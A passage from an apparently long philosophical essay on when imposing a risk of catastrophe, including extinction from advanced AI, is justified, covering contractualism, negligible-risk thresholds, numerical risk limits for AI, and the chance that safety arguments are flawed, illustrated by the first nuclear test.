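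Motorists impose similar risks on one another, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot cannot impose a risk of extinction on an AI company in return. Hansson's final rule lets people exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so the company could offer the farmer better medicine. The company would still need to show why he should face the danger, as well as why the world should accept it.

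Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and what it permits depends largely on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole of modern society, and the comparison is with living outside it, nearly everyone benefits, so the rule could permit almost any single risk. If the system is one project, that project would have to benefit each person it endangers, and few factories could do that. A workable version of the rule would have to take into account what each new risk adds to an otherwise fair arrangement.

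### Justifying a risk to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar demand from a different starting point. According to his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. People can object only for personal reasons, such as how the principle would burden them, and they cannot combine their objections into a larger one. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a technician who is receiving painful electric shocks from television equipment during the World Cup final. Cutting the power would save him but interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. If enough people were watching, someone who added up all their annoyance might let Jones suffer. Scanlon would cut the power, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

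The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick to explain the difficulty. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save them all but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

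Ex post contractualists judge the choice by the harm that people end up suffering. With the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one death is practically certain. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose the safer vaccine.

Ex ante contractualists look at each child's prospects beforehand. Rüger gives a life in full health a value of 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The expected value of the riskier vaccine for each child is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99, against 8 for the safer one. They would therefore choose the riskier vaccine unless life with a paralysed leg was worth more than 9.99. Frick favours this approach because whoever follows it can truthfully tell each child that the choice had been in that child's interest. Scanlon used to hold the ex post view but changed his position,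 crediting Frick's work.

The ex post view may bring back the problem of paralysis, because air travel and bridge-building will almost certainly kill somebody. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, thinks contractualists face a wider dilemma, because many of their principles seem to be aggregation under another name, and the rest would forbid all action if they covered ordinary risky conduct.

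Rüger, who prefers an amended ex post view, argues that Frick's version does involve adding up. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. Someone has to decide where the villain shoots. If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, the hostage inside dies. If he shoots at the others, the glass deflects the bullets but cracks and disfigures the 25 hostages, whose lives fall from 10 to 9.5 on the same scale. When everyone can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists must save her.

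Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. A shot at that box leaves each of them with an expected value of about 9.62, while shots at the others leave them with about 9.52, so Frick's version favours killing whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make a difference. They change the verdict because, when everyone has an equal chance of ending up in each position, each person's expected value equals the group's average, so maximising one maximises the other. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the ex ante view also cannot explain why the unlucky victims should receive compensation.

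### Does it matter how many people are at risk?

Extinction is a severe test for a theory that compares complaints person by person. If a project gives everyone alive a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, each person can complain about his own 1 in 10,000 chance. He could make the same complaint if he were the only one in danger. The strongest individual complaint is therefore the same in both cases, even though the expected number of deaths is 800,000 in the first and 0.0001 in the second.

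This can work in a developer's favour. Suppose a patient will certainly die unless the project goes ahead. Her complaint against stopping it is 10,000 times as strong as anyone's complaint against the risk. Unless contractualists treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it, her complaint alone seems enough to justify going ahead on the ex ante view.

Rethink Priorities accepts a similar but milder result. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and a rescuer can remove either her risk or theirs. The research group thinks ex ante contractualists should probably help Amy, even though helping her would prevent only half an expected death and helping the others would prevent two. It was comparing ways to give to charity, and concluded that contractualists should generally prefer protecting poor people from malaria to reducing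 the risk of extinction.

Some contractualists let the number of people count when the competing claims are close in strength. Scanlon argues that if a rescuer can save either one person or two others, the second of the two could complain if her presence made no difference to the decision. Rethink Priorities suggests that similar reasoning could favour 1,000 people who each have a 49% chance of dying over one person with a 50% chance. But this reasoning would not favour eight billion people over the dying patient, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is far from certain death.

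Contractualists can often object to a risk on the strength of one person's complaint, without adding up the harm to everyone. Someone who faces a 1% chance of death from a project and stands to gain little from it has a serious complaint. She can reject the project unless somebody else has at least as strong a complaint against abandoning it. Rethink Priorities concedes that if extinction from AI is likely enough, and people can reduce the risk by enough, contractualists too should put that work ahead of fighting poverty. The theory has most trouble with a risk that is small for each person but enormous in total, and a system whose developer considers it safe enough to release could easily pose such a risk.

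Other replies go beyond the complaints of people alive today. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) discusses the view that humanity has value in itself and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. This would be a reason to avoid extinction that does not depend on any individual's complaint. Philosophers disagree about whether people who do not yet exist can have complaints. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) finds nothing in contractualism to rule it out. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska, 2025) argues that ex post contractualists should generally give priority to people who certainly exist.

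### When the gamble pays off

A developer that takes a reckless risk may wrong the people it endangers even if no harm results. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote about such "pure" risks in the 1980s. In Smith's version, someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. Smith thinks the man would still regard this as a violation of his rights.

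Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, considers a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian without his noticing. On several plausible accounts she wrongs him, but it is a further question whether she also harms him. The legal scholar Claire Finkelstein thinks that a risk can itself be a harm. Steigleder describes Stephen Perry's opposing argument that talk of risk reflects ignorance. If a toxin makes 25% of exposed workers ill, each worker either has the traits that make him vulnerable or does not, and the 25% figure describes nothing further about his condition. But Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe rights, because people have an interest in the security of their basic interests. Saunders's standard requires only that imposing a risk can wrong people. If risks are also harms, a developer would have to count the exposure itself among the harms it causes,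 even if nothing went wrong.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek offers another explanation in *Imposing Risk* (2017), which is that a risk takes away safe options. He compares it to a trap, which removes the option of stepping safely where it lies, even if nobody was going to step there. In a review for Jotwell, Kenneth Simons doubts that lost options are the main problem. He imagines a surgeon who accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. The sponge could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so it makes none of her choices more dangerous than the others. She would still mind the danger of dying. For most people, the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI would be more like the sponge than the trap, since nothing they did would make them safer.

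Oberdiek and Thomson also disagree about what a person's duties depend on. Thomson held that they depend on the actual facts. On her view, the physicists who ran the first nuclear test had no duty to hold back for fear of igniting the atmosphere, because it could never have caught fire. Some utilitarians likewise judge actions by their actual results. Hansson objects that an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse would then have acted rightly if the bridge held.

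Oberdiek holds that duties depend on what a reasonable person would have found out before acting. This fits Saunders's demand for evidence in advance much better than Thomson's view does. Someone who agreed with Thomson could still recommend gathering evidence, but only as a way to improve the odds of doing the right thing.

### Where the theories agree and differ

It is wrong to impose a serious risk of catastrophe for no benefit or a trivial one on all of these theories except those on which only the actual facts or results count, so this part of Saunders's standard does not depend on choosing between them. The theories differ on what makes a benefit "commensurate". Someone who adds up expected value can accept a benefit to anybody if the total is large enough. Hansson requires an advantage for each person at risk, and contractualists require a justification that each of them could accept.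 Profits or cures that will never reach the farmer could not satisfy Hansson, and they would satisfy contractualists only if other people had strong enough complaints against the company stopping.

The theories also differ on how the number of people exposed matters. McCarthy, like anyone who adds up expected value, holds that a risk to eight billion people needs far more justification than the same risk to one. Contractualists who compare individual complaints can agree only if they let numbers count in some other way.

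None of the theories by itself implies a tenfold safety margin or a demand for overwhelming evidence. Whether either is warranted depends on how badly developers misjudge risks and benefits, and in which direction. A utilitarian and a contractualist could agree about how developers err and still disagree about who has to benefit.

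## When is a risk of catastrophe small enough to ignore?

Saunders asks for a commensurate benefit only where a risk is not negligible. Someone who makes toast does not have to show her neighbours that the benefits justify the risk, and an AI company would not have to show the world this either if its next model were no more dangerous. Risk analysts call the level below which a risk is negligible a de minimis threshold, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

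A risk can be acceptable without being negligible. A patient may accept a drug with a high chance of side effects because she has weighed them against a probable cure. Someone who treats a risk as de minimis, or negligible, leaves it out of the weighing, as Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Against the De Minimis Principle*. Unless its risk is negligible, a developer must therefore show a net benefit before the risk counts as acceptable. Most proposed limits for AI are limits on acceptable risk, even where the numbers resemble those that regulators use for negligible risk.

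### The one-in-a-million convention

American regulators needed thresholds for negligible risk partly because Congress had often written safety laws in absolute terms that nobody could realistically satisfy, as Fiksel describes in *De Minimis Risk*. The best-known threshold is one in a million, but its meaning varies. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a LessWrong post that collects limits from many industries, the US Environmental Protection Agency applies it to the general public's lifetime risk from air pollutants and uses 1 in 10,000 for people who live near the polluting plant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death below one in a million a year as "broadly acceptable" and one above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable.

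A person who ran a one in a million risk every year for 80 years would have a lifetime risk of about one in 12,500, so a limit of one in a million per year is 80 times as permissive as the same limit per lifetime. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), regulators appear to have copied the yearly figure from one another. If they did, its wide use is poor evidence that it is right.

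Both versions limit the chance that a particular person dies. The chance of an event that kills many people together is a separate quantity, which Koessler and colleagues call societal risk. A limit on individual risk alone, like the threshold in McCarthy's chemical case, does not depend on how many people are exposed.

The US Bureau of Reclamation permits a lower probability of dam failure when more people could die. Along part of its scale, ten times as many deaths require a tenth of the probability, which keeps the expected number of deaths constant. If such a scale allowed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing one person, it would allow a 1 in 1 million chance of killing a thousand people and, extended to the whole human population, a 1 in 8 trillion chance of killing everyone. The scale was not designed for extinction, but the principle is general. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the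 philosopher Huw Price writes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

### Objections to ignoring small risks

Any exact cut-off is arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson quote the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a percent larger. Peterson answered that the limit is vague, much as there is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. We can still recognise clear cases, and he thought a lifetime risk of one in a trillion was clearly negligible.

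Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even this depends on how many people are exposed. If the world had 10^20 inhabitants, a one-in-a-trillion risk of death to each would mean 100 million expected deaths. A group of 100 people, however, might reasonably disregard a 1 in 10,000 risk to each, since it amounts to only 0.01 expected deaths. A sensible threshold therefore has to vary with the context, and someone has to decide what the relevant context is.

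Suppose a country has 10,000 districts, and officials in each ignore any product with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone in their district. A new food additive has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone in each district. Every district may ignore the additive, yet it will kill about five people across the country, and the chance that it kills at least one is over 99%. Almost any danger will pass such a test if officials divide it finely enough.

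The obvious remedy, applying the threshold to the whole population over time, is unworkable because a regulator judging whether one chemical's risk is negligible would also have to consider the other chemicals people already use and those that later regulators will approve. This requirement also weakens the best practical argument for thresholds, which is that they might save busy people the work of analysing trivial risks. Lundgren and Stefánsson take that argument from the legal scholar Matthew Adler.

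Their last objection is to rules that require people to ignore small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one has a minute chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. Someone who ignores that chance must call the paints equally good, but the safer one is plainly better. By the same reasoning, a developer should take a free precaution against even a negligible risk.

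Some writers still defend thresholds. Terje Aven and a co-author consider them useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to Aven and his co-author in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, would set the cut-off by how abnormal an outcome is instead of how improbable, as in his account of rights. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections to this in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith has answered them.

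Thresholds are easier to defend against these objections as a working habit than as a principle of rational choice, because nobody can investigate every risk. That defence is weak for powerful AI, because a company about to spend billions of dollars on a model can afford to study whether the model might kill people.

### Small probabilities of extinction

Häggström would not object to releasing GPT-5 if it had a 10^-30 chance of ending civilisation. He thinks he runs a greater risk of starting a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, since chance encounters can have enormous effects, as they did in Sarajevo in 1914. At 10^-30, the expected toll would be less than a billionth of a billionth of a death. If the probability were one in a million, it would be 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

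Häggström gives serious weight to the calculation that a product carrying a one in a million risk of catastrophe must save at least 8,000 lives to justify that risk, but he would not prohibit the product on that basis alone. This is because the calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large harm, and decision theorists disagree about whether such calculations are a sound guide to action.

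Their standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal assigns to the story, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

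Some philosophers accept that Pascal should pay, at least in principle. Others say he should ignore probabilities below some level, but this is another de minimis threshold and faces the same objections. A third option is to cap value, so that beyond some point additional happy days or lives count for almost nothing and no promise can be large enough to justify paying.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whom Häggström cites, showed in 2024 why none of these answers is comfortable. Suppose someone is certain to save a thousand lives and is offered ten times as many in return for cutting the probability of success by 1%, from 100% to 99%. That seems a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 2,000 trades, the probability has fallen to about 1 in 500 million and the number of lives has over 2,000 digits. Anyone who accepts every trade has given up the certainty of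 saving a thousand lives for almost no chance of saving anybody. Avoiding that result requires either refusing an enormous gain at some point because of a slight drop in probability, or denying that a series of improvements must add up to an improvement.

The puzzle matters more if future generations count. Häggström notes that Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10^16 future people raises the 8,000 expected deaths to 10 billion, and that some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies, produce trillions of expected deaths even from a risk of 10^-30. Forbidding risks that small would rule out even everyday acts such as crossing a street. Häggström now regards appeals to future people as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since the people alive today have enough to lose.

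If only people alive today count, the numbers are much less strange. Patrick Lin, one of the philosophers Conn interviewed, worried that a 0.000001% chance of a disaster affecting everyone would "break the math". If the disaster killed all eight billion people, that chance would amount to 80 expected deaths, a toll that road-safety officials deal with routinely. Aviation regulators work with still smaller probabilities. Pascal's mugging is a good reason to distrust calculations that use probabilities like 10^-30, but a poor reason to dismiss a risk of one in a million, let alone one in a hundred.

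### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person should state the highest probability of extinction from AI that they would accept. He called this probability the Faust parameter and put his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's argument is that a risk below 2% would not justify halting AI development, because many other things threaten to destroy humanity and AI might save us from them.

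Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% is not a risk small enough to ignore, since a 2% chance of killing everyone alive means 160 million expected deaths. He accepts the risk in exchange for a benefit, and his figure depends on how dangerous the world would be without advanced AI and how much AI would help. Someone who expected AI to make engineered pandemics more likely before it made them less likely should choose a lower number. One respondent to the Effective Altruism Forum question *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?* gives that as a reason for caution and accepts only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model. Häggström does not state his own parameter, but he places it far above 10^-30 and far below the present danger, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

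Aaronson's 2% covers the continued development of AI as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release. If Altman may run a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably do so again with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same with their models. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98^35, or about 49.3%, and the chance of extinction is about 50.7%. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

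The risks are probably not independent. If the danger depends mostly on a single unknown fact, such as whether current training methods can keep a very capable system under control, then surviving the first few releases is evidence that later ones are safe too, and the total risk grows more slowly. In the extreme case, where one fact settles the outcome for every model, the total stays at 2% however many models companies release. But this holds only if the later models are similar to the earlier ones. Companies release new models because they are more capable, so surviving a hundred weak systems is little evidence that a strong one is safe.

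### One model or the whole industry?

A risk limit can apply to a model, a company or the whole industry, and Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit with a narrower scope has to be stricter. If ten companies each release five models a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 per model permits a total risk of about 1 in 200 a year.

For a person at risk, the total risk from all companies matters, because it makes no difference to her whose model kills her. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) observes that the public bears the risk from all companies together, although most discussions concern the procedures of one company at a time. If there were an overall limit, each company could receive a share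 of it as a risk budget.

At present nobody allocates the shares. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many developers instead consider marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, and that their baselines differ. This can repeat the mistake of the 10,000 districts. Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly danger from the models already available. After twenty releases the danger could have risen by two percentage points, even though every release complied with the rule. Measuring each release against a fixed baseline would at least make the increase visible.

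Yearly limits suit nuclear reactors, which run for decades at a roughly steady risk. The danger from AI may be concentrated in a few years, when companies first build systems that can outwit people. A yearly limit would then have to hold in the worst year, not just on average. If the danger continued indefinitely, a moderate yearly risk would be too high, since a steady 1% a year gives a 50% chance of extinction within 69 years.

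### Numerical limits for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed the best-known strict limit. He wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements" (quoted in Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

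Both steps are open to challenge. Russell's first step, a limit of one in ten million for a meltdown, is much stricter than the American rule for reactor designs. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), designers must show that they expect damage to the reactor core less than once in 10,000 years. (Core damage need not release much radiation, so Russell may have a worse accident in mind.) His second step, which makes extinction only ten to a hundred times less tolerable than a meltdown, is lenient by the standard of a dam engineer's sliding scale. If a meltdown killed a thousand people, extinction would kill eight million times as many, and the scale would lower the limit from one in ten million to one in 80 trillion.

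A former ExxonMobil engineer compares the risks accepted in several fields in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI. Managers of well-run refineries routinely accept, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from any single source. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the odds and volunteer. The closest precedent is Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, who decided he would not continue if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than three in a million. AI Impacts calculates in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* that, with the 1945 population, this limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, close to the 8,000 that troubled Häggström.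 Compton was willing to accept that risk to beat Nazi Germany to the bomb.

The table sets these limits side by side, assuming in each case that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive.

| Limit | What it covers | Basis | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson, 2% | AI development as a whole | AI may prevent other disasters | 160 million |
| Forum answer, 1 in 10,000 | Each new GPT model | Benefits of AI | 800,000 |
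| Compton, 3 in a million | The first nuclear test | His own judgment in wartime | 24,000 |
| Russell, 1 in 100 million | Each year | Nuclear safety | 80 a year |
| Russell, 1 in a billion | Each year | Nuclear safety | 8 a year |

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses an economic model to derive the limit from AI's benefits. For a one-off risk, it gives a limit of 0.28%, which is between Aaronson's figure and the forum answer.

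Borrowing a risk limit from another industry is easier than showing that AI developers meet it. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours or, by Campos and colleagues' calculation, one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Aircraft engineers can support such a figure by testing each part and studying the records of whole fleets. AI developers have no record of catastrophes to count. A calculation that put the risk at one in 100 million would also offer little assurance if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has yet publicly decided what failure rate it would accept from high-risk AI.

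Another approach, from British safety law, requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends this as a way to handle the seemingly infinite severity of extinction. It helps only if the severity is finite, because no expense could be out of proportion to an infinite harm. The approach is still useful alongside a numerical limit, because a developer below the limit would still have to take cheap precautions, as in the playground paint case.

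AI developers mostly set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that each of these thresholds rests on an unstated number for acceptable risk. It describes a kind of conversation SaferAI staff have often had, in which one person says a model is too dangerous even with the planned safeguards, because it could lead to over a million deaths. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and, when asked, calls this acceptable because it would be hard to go much lower and waiting is at least as risky. Their apparent disagreement about safeguards is also a disagreement about how much risk to accept, which no test of the model could settle.

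Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to quantify the risks of AI misuse. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the expected number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm of a successful attack, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They give provisional figures for cyberattacks, based on inputs they describe as illustrative. For biological weapons, one of the areas where a catastrophe seems most plausible, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

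AI developers have said more about how likely they think a catastrophe is than about how much risk they would accept. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Elon Musk has given figures as high as 20%, and Amodei has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates do not all measure the same thing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier interview in which Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, including harm done by people and governments as well as by the models. Axios adds that inside a laboratory, "10%" can mean that someone is very uncertain.

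Even so, differences in definition are too small to account for the gap. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year, a million times Russell's more lenient limit. The full 10% is over 30,000 times the chance that Compton would have accepted, and five times Aaronson's 2%. Estimates like Hubinger's cover the whole industry, so a single release could carry far less risk, and a company could argue that its own share is small. But to support that argument, the company would need an estimate of the risk that remains after its precautions, and MIRI's engineer knew of no major developer that had published one.

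## What follows when nobody can show that the risk is negligible?

Under Saunders's standard, a developer needs a commensurate benefit unless it can show that the risk is negligible. When nobody has a good estimate of the risk, the developer cannot show this, so it needs the benefit even if nobody can prove that the danger is real. Taken literally, however, this standard would demand a special justification for almost everything people do, because nobody can prove that any action is completely safe.

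### Who has to prove what

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses someone who drops a pencil. She cannot prove that this won't destroy the world. But nobody knows of any way that it could, so the world seems just as likely to end if she holds on to the pencil, and the two possibilities cancel out. A danger counts against an action when somebody can explain how the action might cause it and the same explanation does not apply equally to not acting.

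Saunders sets a similar threshold. He calls a decision "high risk" if there are "reasonable arguments" that one of the options carries some risk of disaster, so critics have to supply an argument before the developer has to answer it. Courts may similarly require a party who raises an issue to produce some evidence first, which lawyers call the burden of production. The burden of persuasion falls on whoever will lose if the evidence stays inconclusive. Under Saunders's standard, the critics of an AI system have the burden of production and its developer has the burden of persuasion.

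Price thinks critics should face a light burden of proof when the possible harm is enormous. He objects to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed warnings of extinction from AI as fearmongering, although some of the field's leading scientists had given them. Other leading scientists disagreed, but Price argues that the two sides do not need equally strong evidence. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, he argues that the evidence required depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is worse. Where extinction is possible, wrongly dismissing a warning is far worse than spending time on a false alarm.

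This is a better argument for taking a warning seriously than for stopping a project. Investigating a false alarm does little harm, but a long delay to a technology that could save lives may do a great deal. The developer should still have the burden of persuasion, because it chose to create the danger and because it holds most of the evidence, since outsiders cannot test a model they have never been allowed to use.

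Price describes what can happen when the people who warn of a danger have to prove it. The night before NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold, though they could not prove that they would. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, although nobody had shown that the seals would hold. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

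### When the safety argument may be wrong

A developer could try to meet its burden with a calculation. Suppose that a careful report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. To find the overall chance, one also has to allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

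Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. The figure in the report is P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001), or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000.

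The result depends heavily on the two added numbers, as the table shows for the same report.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

Ord and colleagues look for evidence about the chance that a safety report is wrong. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. These figures make a one in a billion chance of error look absurd, although they don't measure how reliable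 safety reports are.

Mistakes can also enter before anyone does any arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, when its true age is about 4.5 billion years. He did not know that radioactivity supplies some of that heat, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

If a report estimates the risk at one in a billion and its argument is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than the estimate but only very slightly lower. With an estimate of 40%, by contrast, a flawed argument could have overstated the danger just as easily as understated it.

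The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their reasoning fails and the report's figure is right. The overall risk is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, because nobody can look it up. If we find a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe, we are left with whatever we would have believed without the proof, which may be reassuring for a bridge but much less so for a new kind of machine. A second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses can help. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their errors are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

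### The first nuclear test

At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and when two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse and release energy. If each reaction heated the air enough to cause more, the burning could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

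The physicists had a well-tested theory, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that nobody had data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they could not completely rule out ignition. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they supposed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. Even then, the hot air lost energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, which they found disquieting, but no bomb then planned could reach those temperatures.

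Besides the request for further work that Häggström quotes, the last page of LA-602 concedes that the air might burn in some less simple way that the report had not analysed. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive contamination. The missing measurements came in the 1950s from an accelerator at Oak Ridge, and they showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. The report's argument was sound, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1946, a year after the test.

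Bethe's recollections support Saunders, who considers the evidence for the test's safety overwhelming. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the test was safe, and that Enrico Fermi, who took bets on whether the air would ignite, was joking to relieve the tension. But Bethe said this 46 years after the test, when he knew that the air had not ignited. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the first test had been riskier than later bombs would be, because the physicists had needed to extrapolate further from known facts.

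Los Alamos also shows how such calculations can go wrong. In 1954 its designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues observe that the science was mature and the designers knew the stakes were high. This error does not show that the atmospheric calculation was unreliable, since Konopinski and his co-authors had deliberately exaggerated the danger at each step. But anyone in 1945 who put the chance of a serious mistake at one in a million would have been overconfident.

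The limit of three in a million that writers often attribute to Compton is much less well supported than the physics. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959 after interviewing him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would proceed only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

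Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks Compton probably did give the number, because he never corrected the article. But Kent finds nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a number, and Bethe suggested to him through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". The story may show how much risk one senior official thought he could accept in wartime, but it isn't evidence that anybody had measured the risk.

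### Particle colliders

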